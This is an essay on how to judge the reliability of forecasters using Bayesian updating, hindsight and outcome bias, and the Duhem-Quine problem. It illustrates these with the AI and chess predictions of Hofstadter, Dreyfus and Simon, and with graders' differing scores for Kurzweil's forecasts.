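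Suppose a new neighbour tells you that the town's hospital will close next year. You had thought this 10% likely, and you think there is a 50% chance that the neighbour is reliable. A reliable neighbour would say it if and only if it were true, so the probability that she is reliable and says it is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If an unreliable neighbour answers at random, she says it half the time whether or not it is true, so the probability that she is unreliable and says it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The total probability of hearing the claim was 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30, so your trust in her should fall from 50% to 0.05/0.30, or about 17%.

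Your belief in the closure should rise even as your trust in the neighbour falls. The claim is true in all of the 0.05 and in a tenth of the 0.25, which makes 0.075 out of 0.30, or 25%. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested the model in an experiment and found support for it as a description of how people revise their trust.

The method causes problems when different people apply it. Suppose another resident had thought the closure 90% likely. By the same calculation, that resident's trust in the neighbour rises from 50% to 64%. The neighbour then says that the school will close too, which you and the other resident had both considered 50% likely. Your estimate rises to 58% and the other resident's rises to 82%. You now disagree about the school after hearing the same statement, although nobody has yet checked anything the neighbour said.

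In *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, Henderson and Gebharter use a Bayesian model to show that even people who process evidence without bias can diverge in their beliefs simply because they started with different opinions of their sources. Someone who distrusts a forecaster for disagreeing with them will give little weight to what the forecaster says next, including anything that would have corrected the original mistake.

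In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a perfectly reliable source never misses, so a single known miss would reduce trust to zero, which is a poor fit for forecasters. In 2011 the philosopher Erik Olsson proposed a model that allows for any level of accuracy, from always right, through no better than chance, to always wrong. Reports that agree with what you already believe raise your estimate of the source's accuracy, and reports that disagree lower it.

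Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, tested this strategy in simulations. A simulated agent received ten reports from one source about whether a claim was true. The source's real accuracy ranged from 0% to 100% in five-point steps, and the researchers ran each combination of settings a thousand times. One version of the agent revised its trust in the source after every report, as in Olsson's model, while another kept its trust fixed at about two thirds.

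When the agents began with no opinion about the claim, revising their trust in the source barely changed the accuracy of their final beliefs. The revising agent did especially badly with sources that were usually wrong. It began with mild trust, so it believed the first false reports and then took later ones as evidence that the source was good. Agents who knew in advance how often claims of that kind were true could judge the source better, but their beliefs about the claim itself became only slightly more accurate.

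Updating in steps causes a further error. Suppose that in Bovens and Hartmann's model you start with a 50% chance that the claim is true and a 50% chance that the source is reliable, and the source asserts the claim twice. If you correctly consider both reports together, the probability of the claim rises to 83%. If you update after the first report and use the results as your starting point for the second, it rises to 90%. Updating in steps leaves out that, once the source has asserted the claim, it can be reliable only if the claim is true. People usually have to take such shortcuts because they can't remember every report and redo the whole calculation each time.

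Often the only way to judge a source is by how plausible their claims are, and you should trust a stranger less after they say the Moon is hollow. But this method can't correct a mistake in the beliefs you start from, whereas a failed prediction can, because its deadline passes whatever you believe. When some of a forecaster's predictions have been settled, trust should rest mainly on those. If you trust someone mostly because they agree with you, their agreement on the next question shouldn't make you much more confident.

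### How knowing the outcome distorts judgment

The calculations also need an estimate of how often a good forecaster would have missed, and people usually make that estimate after learning what happened. *Hindsight bias*, the tendency to think a known outcome could have been foreseen, can make the estimate too low. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on this bias in 1975, later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

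In the first experiment, students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying how the event had ended. Each of these groups read a different ending, so most of the endings were false. Students who read that the British had won gave a British victory a probability of 57% on average, compared with 34% among those who read no ending. Across the events, adding an ending raised its estimated probability in all 24 cases, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

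Seeing an outcome can justify thinking it somewhat more likely than you did before. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. If you have drawn two of each and the next ball is blue, you should now think blue more likely than you did before that draw. The error is believing that you, or anyone else, would have thought so beforehand.

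Fischhoff's other two experiments tested for that error. In one, 80 students read the accounts with their endings and tried to answer as if they did not know what had happened. The ending still raised their estimates by an average of 9.2 points. In the other, 94 students estimated the probabilities that students elsewhere would have given, and those who had read an ending gave estimates that were 8.7 points too high. Judging an old forecast is a very similar task, because it requires working out what a sensible person would have said at the time.

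A shift of that size can change how overconfident a forecaster looks. Suppose a forecaster gave an event an 80% chance and it didn't happen. If a well-informed person would have said 70%, the forecaster was ten points too confident. But a judge who knows that the event didn't happen may imagine that a well-informed person would have said 60%, which makes the forecaster look twenty points too confident.

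People misremember their own forecasts in the same way. Fischhoff and Beyth had students estimate the chances of various results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and several months later, the students tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of them tended to recall higher probabilities than they had given (67% after two weeks and 84% after three months or more). For events they believed had not happened, only 57% tended to recall lower probabilities.

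Later research is less clear about the size of the effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small effect, a correlation of 0.17. FORRT, an open-science group, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work and two failures in its record *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 participants and found an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference; when they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was 0.12 standard deviations. The other failure has a nearly identical title and conclusion, so it may come from the same data. The bias is probably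 real, but a judge shouldn't assume that it always amounts to ten points.

*Outcome bias* is a different error. It means thinking worse of a decision because it turned out badly, even when you know the exact odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, had 20 students rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but killed 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. The risk was 8% in both versions, so the man's death was not evidence about the quality of the decision.

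*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated this case with a larger sample of 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The difference was 1.1 standard deviations when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did. The bias appeared even among the 44 participants who said outcomes should not count.

Two of Baron and Hershey's other experiments concern trust in a person's future judgment. In one, students predicted a physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. Good outcomes raised the predictions by an average of 3.4 points, even though the researchers had excluded anyone who thought that outcomes were relevant. At that rate, it would take many lucky or unlucky results to change a reputation much.

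In the other, which produced a more striking result, members of a class on decision-making imagined that a fellow student was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the student drew first from the unknown deck and then from the half-red one. Switching was sensible after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck had few red ones. After a red card, it would have been better to stay, so the student who lost both draws had chosen better than the one who won both.

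The class judged them the other way round, deferring on the basis of luck. When the student had won, 13 people became more willing to let the student choose for them again and 1 became less willing. When the student had lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. In each case, about half the group didn't change their minds.

A judge should still take outcomes into account. Baron and Hershey gave their participants all the relevant information, so the outcome could add nothing. A reader judging a real forecaster doesn't know what the forecaster knew or how well they reasoned, and the outcome is evidence about both. It is correct to lower your trust by the amount the likelihood ratio supports, and any further reduction is outcome bias.

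According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct how things looked beforehand might work. For an old prediction, the most reliable way to do this is to find out what other informed people expected at the time. In 1984, for example, experts could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human chess player, though Deep Blue's victory may now seem inevitable.

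## Finding which belief failed

A prediction usually rests on several beliefs. If it fails, at least one of them is probably false, but the failure doesn't show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. The physicist Pierre Duhem described it for physics experiments in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to beliefs in general in 1951.

In the 1840s, Uranus was not quite where Newton's law of gravity implied it should be. The calculation also assumed that astronomers knew of every large body pulling on the planet. Urbain Le Verrier suspected that this assumption was wrong and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune there. Mercury's orbit was slightly off too, so Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein showed that this time Newton's law was wrong. The two failures had looked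 alike, and astronomers needed further evidence to tell which belief to give up.

The same problem arises when you judge a forecaster, because the false belief may also support their other forecasts. A *shared premise* is a belief that both the failed prediction and another forecast depend on. If the shared premise was false, the other forecast deserves less trust too. If the error was in something that mattered only to the failed prediction, the other forecast still deserves most of the trust it had.

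### Listing the premises

Forecasters rarely list their premises, so the judge has to reconstruct them. Armstrong and colleagues recommend including assumptions that the forecaster was not aware of making. Their example is the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued in 1961 that artificial intelligence was impossible. The logician Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system containing arithmetic has a true statement it can't prove, and Lucas thought that people, unlike machines, can see that such a statement is true. His argument assumes that a real computer program is more like a perfect logical system than like a person, who copes despite believing some contradictory things. The debate should focus on that assumption, since you can reject it and still accept Gödel's proof.

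Some forecasts extend a pattern from the past and seem to have no premises. For these, Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would still have appeared. They try this on a model by the economist Robin Hanson, which uses the timing of earlier revolutions, such as farming and industry, to estimate when the next will come. If Europe had had little coal, the industrial revolution might have started much later. The model therefore depends on the assumption that such accidents don't matter much, and critics can dispute that assumption directly.

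How the event came about is usually the best clue to which premise was false. Suppose a friend warns that you will miss your train because the roads are jammed. You reach the station twenty minutes late and catch the train only because it is late too. Your friend was wrong to assume the train would be on time, but their opinion of the traffic was right and is still worth listening to next time.

### Hofstadter's reasons for his chess prediction

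Hofstadter's prediction comes from a list of ten "Questions and Speculations" near the end of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He declined to call his responses answers and warned that his opinions might change, so he wasn't claiming much confidence. One question is whether there will be chess programs that can beat anyone. He says no, because although programs that can beat anyone may appear, they will have general intelligence rather than just play chess, and they will be as temperamental as people. He imagines inviting one to play and hearing, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

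He also gave a reason, which breaks down into these premises:

1. Beating everyone at chess takes real intelligence.
2. Real intelligence requires an ability to "jump out of the system", that is, to step back from a task and see it as a whole.
3. A program with that ability can't be confined to a single task.

Deep Blue beat the world champion and could do nothing else, so the premises can't all be true. According to Davis, it understood little even about chess, and could not say what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Deep Blue won without being able to step back from the game, so great chess does not require that ability. Its victory did not test the third premise, which concerns programs that have the ability.

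The first two premises illustrate the Duhem–Quine problem, because a defender can save either by giving up the other. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report on the 1996 match, quotes Simon as saying, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking." Someone who agrees can keep the belief that great chess takes intelligence and drop the belief that intelligence involves stepping back. But nobody can keep both, and Hofstadter needed both to conclude that a champion program would be a general intelligence.

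The belief that unbeatable chess needs general intelligence is separate from the belief that general intelligence is far off. A person who held both would have expected no champion program for a long time. A person who held the first but thought general intelligence was near would have expected a champion soon. Deep Blue refuted only the first belief. Because it had no general intelligence, its victory was little evidence of how soon a machine might have it. Anyone who took the result to mean that machines would soon match people at everything was still assuming, as Hofstadter had, that unbeatable chess needs general intelligence.

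Simon had made a related mistake. He admitted to the Times that he had not foreseen brute force bringing computers level with people. He and Hofstadter both wrongly expected a champion program to find its moves somewhat as people do. Simon thought programmers would manage that within ten years, so he predicted a champion too early. Hofstadter thought it would take a complete mind, so he predicted that no mere chess program would ever be champion. Sorting forecasters into optimists and pessimists would have hidden the mistake they shared.

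### How far the damage spreads

Hofstadter's belief about chess can be seen as one case of a broader premise, G, that machines need general intelligence to do tasks that require deep thought from people. Suppose you think G is 70% likely to be true, and that the forecast "no mere chess program will beat everyone" has a 90% chance of holding if G is true and a 30% chance if it is false. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the failure of one forecast should affect your confidence in others.

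Before the result, the forecast's chance of holding is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. Then it fails. The chance that G is true and the forecast fails was 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and the chance that G is false and the forecast fails was 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. So the probability of G after the failure is:

0.07 / (0.07 + 0.21) = 0.25

A second forecast is that no program without general intelligence will write great music. If it depends on G to the same degree, it also started at 72% and should now fall to 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 45%, even though there is no new evidence about music. A forecast unrelated to G, such as one about next year's wheat harvest, should not change.

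Most forecasts fall somewhere in between. You can find the change for any of them by multiplying the change in G by how much the forecast depends on it:

change in forecast = (chance if G is true − chance if G is false) × change in G

| Forecast | Chance if G is true | Chance if G is false | Before the chess result | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music, as dependent on G as chess | 90% | 30% | 72% | 45% |
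| One that depends on G only slightly | 70% | 50% | 64% | 55% |
| One unrelated to G | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

This calculation takes for granted that chess is something that takes people deep thought. If you doubt that too, the failure could be due to either belief. Suppose that the chess forecast has a 90% chance of holding only if both are true, and a 30% chance otherwise. Suppose also that your doubts about the two are unrelated. The effect of the failure then depends on how sure you were about chess:

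| Confidence that chess takes deep thought, before | The same confidence, after | G, after | Music forecast, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 25% | 45% |
| 90% | 78% | 35% | 51% |
| 60% | 38% | 53% | 62% |

The belief that failed is probably the one you were less sure of. Someone who had always suspected that chess was a shallow game can reasonably go on trusting G, but someone who was almost certain that chess was deep can't, and should now be much less confident about music.

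### Whether reclassifying chess was learning or rescue

Hofstadter admitted his error in 1996. "I used to think chess required thought," he told the Times, adding that he now realised it didn't. He then drew two lessons that are hard to reconcile.

One possibility was that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could bypass deep thinking, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". That amounts to giving up G, at least for chess. And if a machine can bypass thought in chess, it may be able to do so in music too.

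The other lesson was that chess is a lesser activity than he had believed. He called it "cerebral and intellectual" but said it lacks the emotional depth of music and literature, which require a soul. This let him keep G but exclude chess from the activities it covers, so the forecast about music survives. But as The Spokesman-Review notes, *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had treated chess as a creative pursuit in which the potential for excellence was as unlimited as in music or literature. That puts the Hofstadter of 1979 near the top of the second table. The chess result should have lowered his confidence about music considerably, and moving chess to a lower category let him avoid most of that reduction.

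Reclassifying a task after a machine has done it can be legitimate. It is more convincing if the reason was available beforehand and also implies something about other tasks. The philosopher John Searle, in the same report, called chess mathematically trivial because both players can see everything relevant and every position has a best move. People could have given that reason in 1979, and it also applies to the board game go, which a technology expert in the report suggested as a new test for machines. In 2016 a program beat one of the world's best go players.

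Hofstadter's reason is weaker by this standard. Chess was as unrelated to mortality and joy in 1979 as it was in 1996, but he had not treated that as important when he made the prediction. Still, he allowed that he might be wrong again. He said he would find it terrible if a computer produced great music or literature, but he did not say this could never happen.

After Deep Blue's victory, Time's *How Hard Is Chess* drew the lesson that required the bigger change in belief. It said the machine had no more of a mind than a flowerpot, but accepted that machines can do all sorts of things people had thought only minds could do. Anyone who accepts this can no longer argue that mindless machines can't do a task just because people need a mind to do it.

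In January 2007 Hofstadter said he would not have predicted that a "rather boring kind of chess program architecture" would defeat the world champion, or that a car would drive itself across the Nevada desert. Both had happened a little sooner than he would have thought. He took this as a sign that there might be some truth in the idea that faster computers would lead to machines with something in common with human minds, though he declined to say when. This is a good example of tracing a miss to other beliefs, because he let two surprises that pointed the same way affect his view of a third question, the pace of progress.

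He also said that the chess program had no intelligence and that the car was closer to a thermostat than to a human mind. Both descriptions were fair, since each machine could do only one thing. But if a forecaster concludes from every machine's success that the task never needed a mind, no success can count against the belief that the remaining tasks need one.

### What Dreyfus wrote about chess

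Dreyfus reported that a ten-year-old had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program in 1960. In the popular version, he declared that no computer could beat a ten-year-old at chess, and then a computer beat him. The sentence that critics quoted against him comes a few pages after the report, at the end of a review of existing programs. He begins it "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess", and adds that Simon's deadline for a world champion was only two years away.

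Papert reports that the chess program Mac Hack "very roundly trounced" Dreyfus while one of Dreyfus's later papers was in press. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the moves, and its only comment was a quotation from Dreyfus starting from "no chess program can". Dreyfus objected that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. Papert noted that "no program can" may mean either that no such program exists or that none is possible. But the newsletter had left out the word "Still" before "no chess program can". That word settles the question in Dreyfus's favour, because it makes the sentence a description of the programs of 1965.

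The stronger version of Dreyfus's claim kept spreading. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) complained that Alvin Toffler had attributed to him, in *Future Shock*, the claim that no computer would ever play even amateur chess. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* attributes to the 1992 edition of Dreyfus's book the claim that formidable chess computers would forever remain science fiction. It would have been strange for him to write that four years after the computer Deep Thought had beaten a grandmaster. The 1972 edition more carefully calls activities such as chess "in principle reproducible but in fact intractable" and leaves how far programs could get as an empirical question.

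But the defence covers only one sentence, and Dreyfus did make predictions about chess in the 1965 report. He put chess among the activities in which significant progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". He argued that to judge a position, a program must know which pieces are in danger. That depends on who is ahead, who is attacking and whether a checkmate is coming, and some of those things depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. Dreyfus thought people avoid this circularity by making their idea of danger only as precise as the current move requires. A computer, he argued, needs everything defined in advance, so it must either use a crude definition and play crudely, or follow the full definition in a loop and never move.

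Deep Blue's success disproved the premise that crude definitions must produce crude play. Programs did use much cruder definitions than a master's, but a program that can't define danger can still play out the next several moves and check whether it loses the piece. With enough speed, looking ahead made up for most of what the definitions left out.

### Papert's dilemma

Papert asked Dreyfus whether Mac Hack was a significant development, and argued that either answer would damage his case. If Dreyfus said no, because the program merely played respectable tournament chess, then he was now claiming only that machines would not equal the greatest human performers, and he could hardly accuse researchers of self-delusion for hoping to match ordinary people. If he said yes, he had to explain why anyone should trust his method on language or vision after it had misled him about chess.

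In 1972 Dreyfus admitted that Mac Hack had beaten him, but called himself a rank amateur and the program's success limited. He wrote that it had lost all its tournament games in the past two years and seemed to have reached "a point of saturation", as he would expect given the limits of digital computers. He may have been right that Mac Hack had stalled. But during the next few years other programs overtook it by examining every move, and in 1978 one of them won a game against Levy.

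Papert asked whether the mistake was personal or came from the method. Dreyfus twice saw that chess programs had stopped improving and inferred that digital computers were near their limit, and the second time he had his own defeat as a warning. Other people made much the same inference without his philosophy. He quotes the chess master Adriaan de Groot, who had little hope in 1964 that programs would improve substantially. He also quotes another master, Eliot Hearst, who thought in 1967 that Mac Hack's results gave de Groot no reason to change his mind. The fault was more likely in the inference than in a careless slip, which probably would not have recurred or been made by two chess masters as well.

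Papert had already pointed out that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade, without asking whether one "with a thousand or a million times as much capacity" would do better. Deep Blue examined about 180,000 times as many positions per second as a leading program of 1962. The test that Armstrong and colleagues propose, which involves imagining a different history, would have exposed this gap in 1965. It is far from obvious that the first chess programs would have stalled where they did if their programmers had had much faster machines.

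### What credit Dreyfus deserves

Much of Dreyfus's criticism of the field was still good. Armstrong and colleagues call his work very prescient, especially for an outsider with no background in computing. He saw a pattern of early success followed by grand claims and then unexpected difficulties. He also stressed how much people rely on context and unconscious processes, and how ambiguous ordinary language is. Armstrong and colleagues think his critics should have taken him more seriously, though his hostile tone made that difficult.

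The best evidence for this view comes from machine translation. In 1965 Dreyfus called it the field's most unequivocal failure, after five government agencies had spent about $16 million on it. The following year, a National Academy of Sciences report found no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation. The General Problem Solver also failed. Newell and Simon had presented it as a step towards a general theory of thinking, but in 1967 Newell and a colleague wrote that the program "should be laid to rest".

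Armstrong and colleagues also credit Dreyfus with correctly expecting decent chess computers to be a long way off. That seems too generous. By the end of 1967, Mac Hack was playing at roughly the level of an average American tournament player, so Dreyfus was right only if "decent" means much better than that.

A more general objection is that a critic who always says no deserves little credit for being right. If four out of five ambitious projects fail, someone who dismisses every project will be right 80% of the time. But the dismissals don't help you predict which projects will succeed. Their likelihood ratio is 1, because the critic is just as likely to dismiss a project that will succeed as one that will fail.

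A second critic rejects 90% of the projects that will fail and 40% of those that will succeed. This critic is right 84% of the time, only slightly more often than the first, but is much more useful. A rejection raises the chance of failure from 80% to 90%, and an endorsement lowers it to 40%.

Dreyfus was somewhere between these critics. He rejected nearly all the field's ambitious claims, which anyone could have done by assuming that enthusiasts are usually too hopeful. But he expected further progress on problems with simple, explicit rules, such as proofs in elementary logic. He also thought that a chess player who could call on a machine to calculate variations "would be a formidable opponent". And he explained why he expected some tasks to be harder than others, so readers could check his reasons as well as his conclusions.

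### Dreyfus's limits in 2026

The 1965 report included a table of which activities digital computers could handle. It listed translation and riddles among the totally intractable activities, and chess and difficult proofs among those on which computers could make a little headway. All the activities below come from these two groups.

| Activity | What Dreyfus thought it required | Digital computers in December 2026 |
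|---|---|---|
| Chess and go | Overall intuition as well as calculation | Beat every human player |
| Proofs in areas of mathematics with no mechanical procedure | Intuition as well as calculation | Prove major theorems |
| Translating ordinary language | Understanding words in context | Translate most ordinary prose well |
| Recognising varied and distorted patterns | Seeing what is typical of a kind | Recognise faces and handwriting routinely |
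| Riddles | A perceptive guess | Solve them and invent new ones |

These have all failed as claims about what digital computers can do. Dreyfus had set aside the question of whether machines could be conscious, and asked how far a digital computer could exhibit simple intelligent behaviour, such as playing games, reading sentences and recognising patterns. So the claims fail even if, as a defender might reply, the machines don't really understand what they translate.

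His distinction between the two groups deserves some credit. He drew it before he lost to Mac Hack, so he did not invent it to explain away the defeat. It implied that chess would be easier for computers than translation, and the champion chess program came many years before good translation. The ranking was partly wrong, because computers produced good translations before they could prove major theorems.

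Separating two beliefs that he usually stated together helps show what else in his work to trust. He believed that programmers could not capture human understanding in explicit rules. He also believed that a digital computer could only ever use explicit rules, and that handling language would therefore take a different kind of machine. In a 1967 paper he added that such a machine would need a body.

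The belief about rules has held up well. Decades of attempts to write down the rules of ordinary language produced little that worked outside narrow subjects. The programs that succeeded are neural networks, which adjust millions or billions of internal numbers while processing examples. Nobody writes their rules of grammar or meaning by hand. Dreyfus liked to quote Shannon's hope for a computer that would work with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which fits neural networks better than it fits the programs Dreyfus was criticising.

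The belief about digital computers was false, because these networks run on them, and most of those that use language have no body. Dreyfus had reason to consider this possible. In his 1972 book, he accepted that a digital machine can simulate any process with a precise mathematical description. He added in an endnote that, in theory, "a neural net of sufficient complexity could learn", and that readers should keep this in mind. He also described human abilities as unprogrammable only by "presently conceivable techniques", which left some room for later ones to succeed. But in his conclusion he looked ahead to "nondigital automata", as though his concessions about simulation and neural nets made no difference.

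A reader in 1972 could have separated the two beliefs using the evidence available then. The failures in translation were good evidence that hand-written rules would not be enough, but much weaker evidence about other ways of using a digital computer. Mac Hack had already shown that Dreyfus was too quick to treat the limits of existing programs as limits of digital computers.

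## Grading the whole record

Simon, Dreyfus and Hofstadter made many predictions, but most people know only the ones about chess. People remember predictions that were strikingly wrong or strikingly right and forget the dull ones. To find out how reliable a forecaster is, a judge has to grade the whole record, or a part of it that wasn't chosen for its errors.

### How selection distorts a record

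A *selection effect* is a distortion caused by people being more likely to remember or count some predictions than others. Suppose a forecaster made 200 predictions and 140 came true, but people remember only the fifteen spectacular ones, ten misses and five hits. The forecaster was right 70% of the time but seems to have been right only 33% of the time. Bold forecasters have more spectacular hits and misses than cautious ones, so their reputations depend heavily on which predictions people choose to mention.

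Searching for errors distorts the record even if every error is genuine. In the earlier calculation, the calibrated forecaster misses 10% of their 90% claims and the overconfident one misses 40%. If you pick one claim at random and it turns out false, the odds that the forecaster is overconfident rise fourfold. If a critic instead searches twenty of these claims for a false one to show you, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, for the calibrated forecaster and almost 100% for the overconfident one. Seeing the critic's example therefore raises the odds of overconfidence by a factor of only about 1.1.

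Admirers can also cite only a forecaster's hits. Dan Luu, an engineer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists, points out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% of them right still has twenty successes to advertise.

### A procedure for grading

The remedy is to grade everything by rules that nobody can adjust once the score is known:

1. Fix the sources. Choose the books, articles and years before looking for errors in them, and choose the forecaster for some reason other than a famous hit or miss.
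2. List every checkable prediction before grading any. Leave out statements that something "may" happen, since no outcome could refute them, and decide whether a sentence containing four claims counts as one prediction or four.
3. Use several graders who have no stake in the result and who work separately. If they disagree about a prediction, its wording was probably vague.
4. Write the rules for near misses in advance, including how late an event can be and how widespread something must be to count as "common". Report near misses separately so that readers can apply their own rule.
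5. Compare the score with a baseline, such as the score of someone who assumed that nothing would change.

A hit rate means little without a baseline, which people often leave out. Suppose a futurist lists 100 changes and 42 of them happen. Someone who said that none would happen would have been right 58 times, but would have given no hint of which changes to prepare for. A more informative baseline is what well-informed people expected at the time. Getting 42 hits is impressive if they would have given each change a 20% chance, but poor if they would have said 60%. *Some historical evaluations of forecasting* reports that Tetlock used basic computer algorithms as the benchmark for his political experts.

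The futurist's confidence matters too. If the futurist was 90% sure of every item, the Brier score is 0.47, which is worse than the 0.25 from giving every item 50% or the 0.29 from a skeptic who gave every item 20%. The list can still be a good source of ideas even if its probabilities are bad.

### Ray Kurzweil: 86%, 42% or 7%

Three graders have scored Ray Kurzweil's predictions and reached very different results, which shows how much these choices matter. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) made predictions for 2009, 2019 and later years. Kurzweil graded the 2009 predictions himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). Armstrong and colleagues recruited nine volunteers to grade them, each in a random order. Luu graded a list of predictions on Wikipedia because one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited it in support of Kurzweil's 86% score.

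| Grader | Predictions | What counted as a success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147, all for 2009 | Correct, or likely to be within a couple of years | 127 (86%) |
| Armstrong and colleagues | The 2009 predictions, split into 172 statements | True or weakly true by 2011 | 42% of 531 assessments |
| Luu | 59, more than half of them for 2019 | True as written, on time | 4 (7%) |

Part of the gap between 42% and 7% comes from the dates, since predicting twenty years ahead is harder than predicting ten. In the 2014 study, 27% of the assessments were "true" without qualification. Armstrong later had volunteers grade 105 of the predictions for 2019, and Luu reports that only about 12% of those ratings were "true". Some of the 2019 misses have since come true. For example, Kurzweil expected computers to be creating work in every field of the arts by 2019, and they now make art and music.

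Kurzweil's 86% and the volunteers' 42% are both scores for predictions about the same year from the same book, so the dates can't explain the gap. His leniency about lateness can't explain it either, because only 12 of his 127 successes were late, and he would still score 78% without them. Most of the difference must come from how the graders interpreted the wording of the predictions.

Kurzweil graded his own predictions generously. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and he marked this correct, citing among other things a range of jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. He had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He called that "essentially correct" after counting the printer on a person's desk and noting that single devices were starting to contain several processors.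 He also marked as correct a prediction that computer databases would hold patients' lifetime records, although only 38% of American doctors reported using even a partial system. He explained that he had not predicted that this would be common.

The jacket prediction is useless by the volunteers' test of whether it would have helped someone planning in 1999, because a clothing company already knew that people would carry things in their pockets.

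Luu read the predictions literally. In one, Kurzweil predicted that people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked it false because only the book-sized ones existed, whereas Kurzweil had called a very similar prediction "essentially correct". A grader who split it into four would have given one hit and three misses. Luu also gave no credit for eyeglass displays that only a few specialised users had, because pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999. This was a good reason, since the "nothing changes" baseline would have earned the same credit. But literal reading can also be too harsh. Luu failed the prediction that all students would have access to computers by 2019 because it was true only in some places, yet a school that had planned for it in 1999 would have done well.

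The score also depends on how vague and weakly true statements are counted. The nine volunteers could not classify 11% of the statements they assessed, and these still count in the total. Excluding them raises the share of true or weakly true assessments from 42% to 48%. Keeping them in but counting only "true" assessments lowers it from 42% to 27%.

Different graders also disagree. A separate group of volunteers, recruited through the website Youtopia, rated 30% of the statements true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false, according to *Assessing Kurzweil*. Armstrong and colleagues gave these ratings less weight because they were neither blind nor randomised. Their own data are also limited, with about three assessments per statement and nearly a third of all assessments coming from one volunteer. But giving all nine volunteers equal weight changed the result by only about one percentage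 point.

A neutral reader would therefore probably accept between 30% and 50% of the 2009 predictions. Luu's 7% is a good reason not to take Kurzweil's longer forecasts at face value. Kurzweil's own 86% should carry no weight. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that in an earlier count he marked 102 of the 108 predictions he found in the same book, or 94%, as entirely or essentially correct.

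Forecasters often give themselves high grades. In the blog post *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, another futurist reported that 66% of his team's forecasts were correct and another 22% were essentially correct. Retelling can inflate such figures further. Kurzweil told Fortune (2017) that 86% of his predictions were correct and 78% were right to the year, and he counted his prediction of self-driving cars by 2009 as a miss. But AI for Good, a site run by the United Nations telecommunications agency, quotes him as saying that 86% were "correct to the year".

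Kurzweil makes two fair points about his critics. The first is that one commentator listed five of his misses and only three of his hits, which is a biased sample whatever his true score. The second is that a short delay doesn't refute a prediction. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test by convincing a judge in a typed conversation that it is human. If one passed in 2033, Kurzweil argues, Kapor would win the bet, but Kurzweil's picture of the future would be nearer the truth because Kapor thinks he is wrong by centuries. That is a good argument for ranking Kurzweil above Kapor, but it doesn't justify counting late predictions as correct when calculating his accuracy rate.

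### Kurzweil's chess forecast

The Wikipedia list omitted one of Kurzweil's best predictions. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he wrote in the 1980s, he forecast that a computer would defeat the world chess champion. Kurzweil gives his deadline as 1998, while AI for Good and Luu give it as 2000. Deep Blue won in 1997, before either deadline. The forecast had a date, nobody disputes the outcome, and experts were still divided on the question in 1984. Deep Blue also won because computers had become faster, the trend on which Kurzweil based most of his forecasts, so he seems to have been right for roughly the right reason. The forecast was less daring by the time the book came out in 1990, two years after Deep Thought beat a grandmaster.

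This hit would raise Luu's count to 5 out of 60, or 8%. But Luu names two bad misses that the list also left out. Kurzweil predicted that life expectancy would exceed 100 by 2019. In 2001 he also predicted that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year, which would have let people put off death indefinitely. With all three predictions added, the score is 5 out of 62, which is still 8%. Someone could truthfully introduce Kurzweil as the man who foresaw Deep Blue or as the man who expected the end of ageing by 2011, but neither description reflects his overall record.

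### Whether to trust his model more than his judgement

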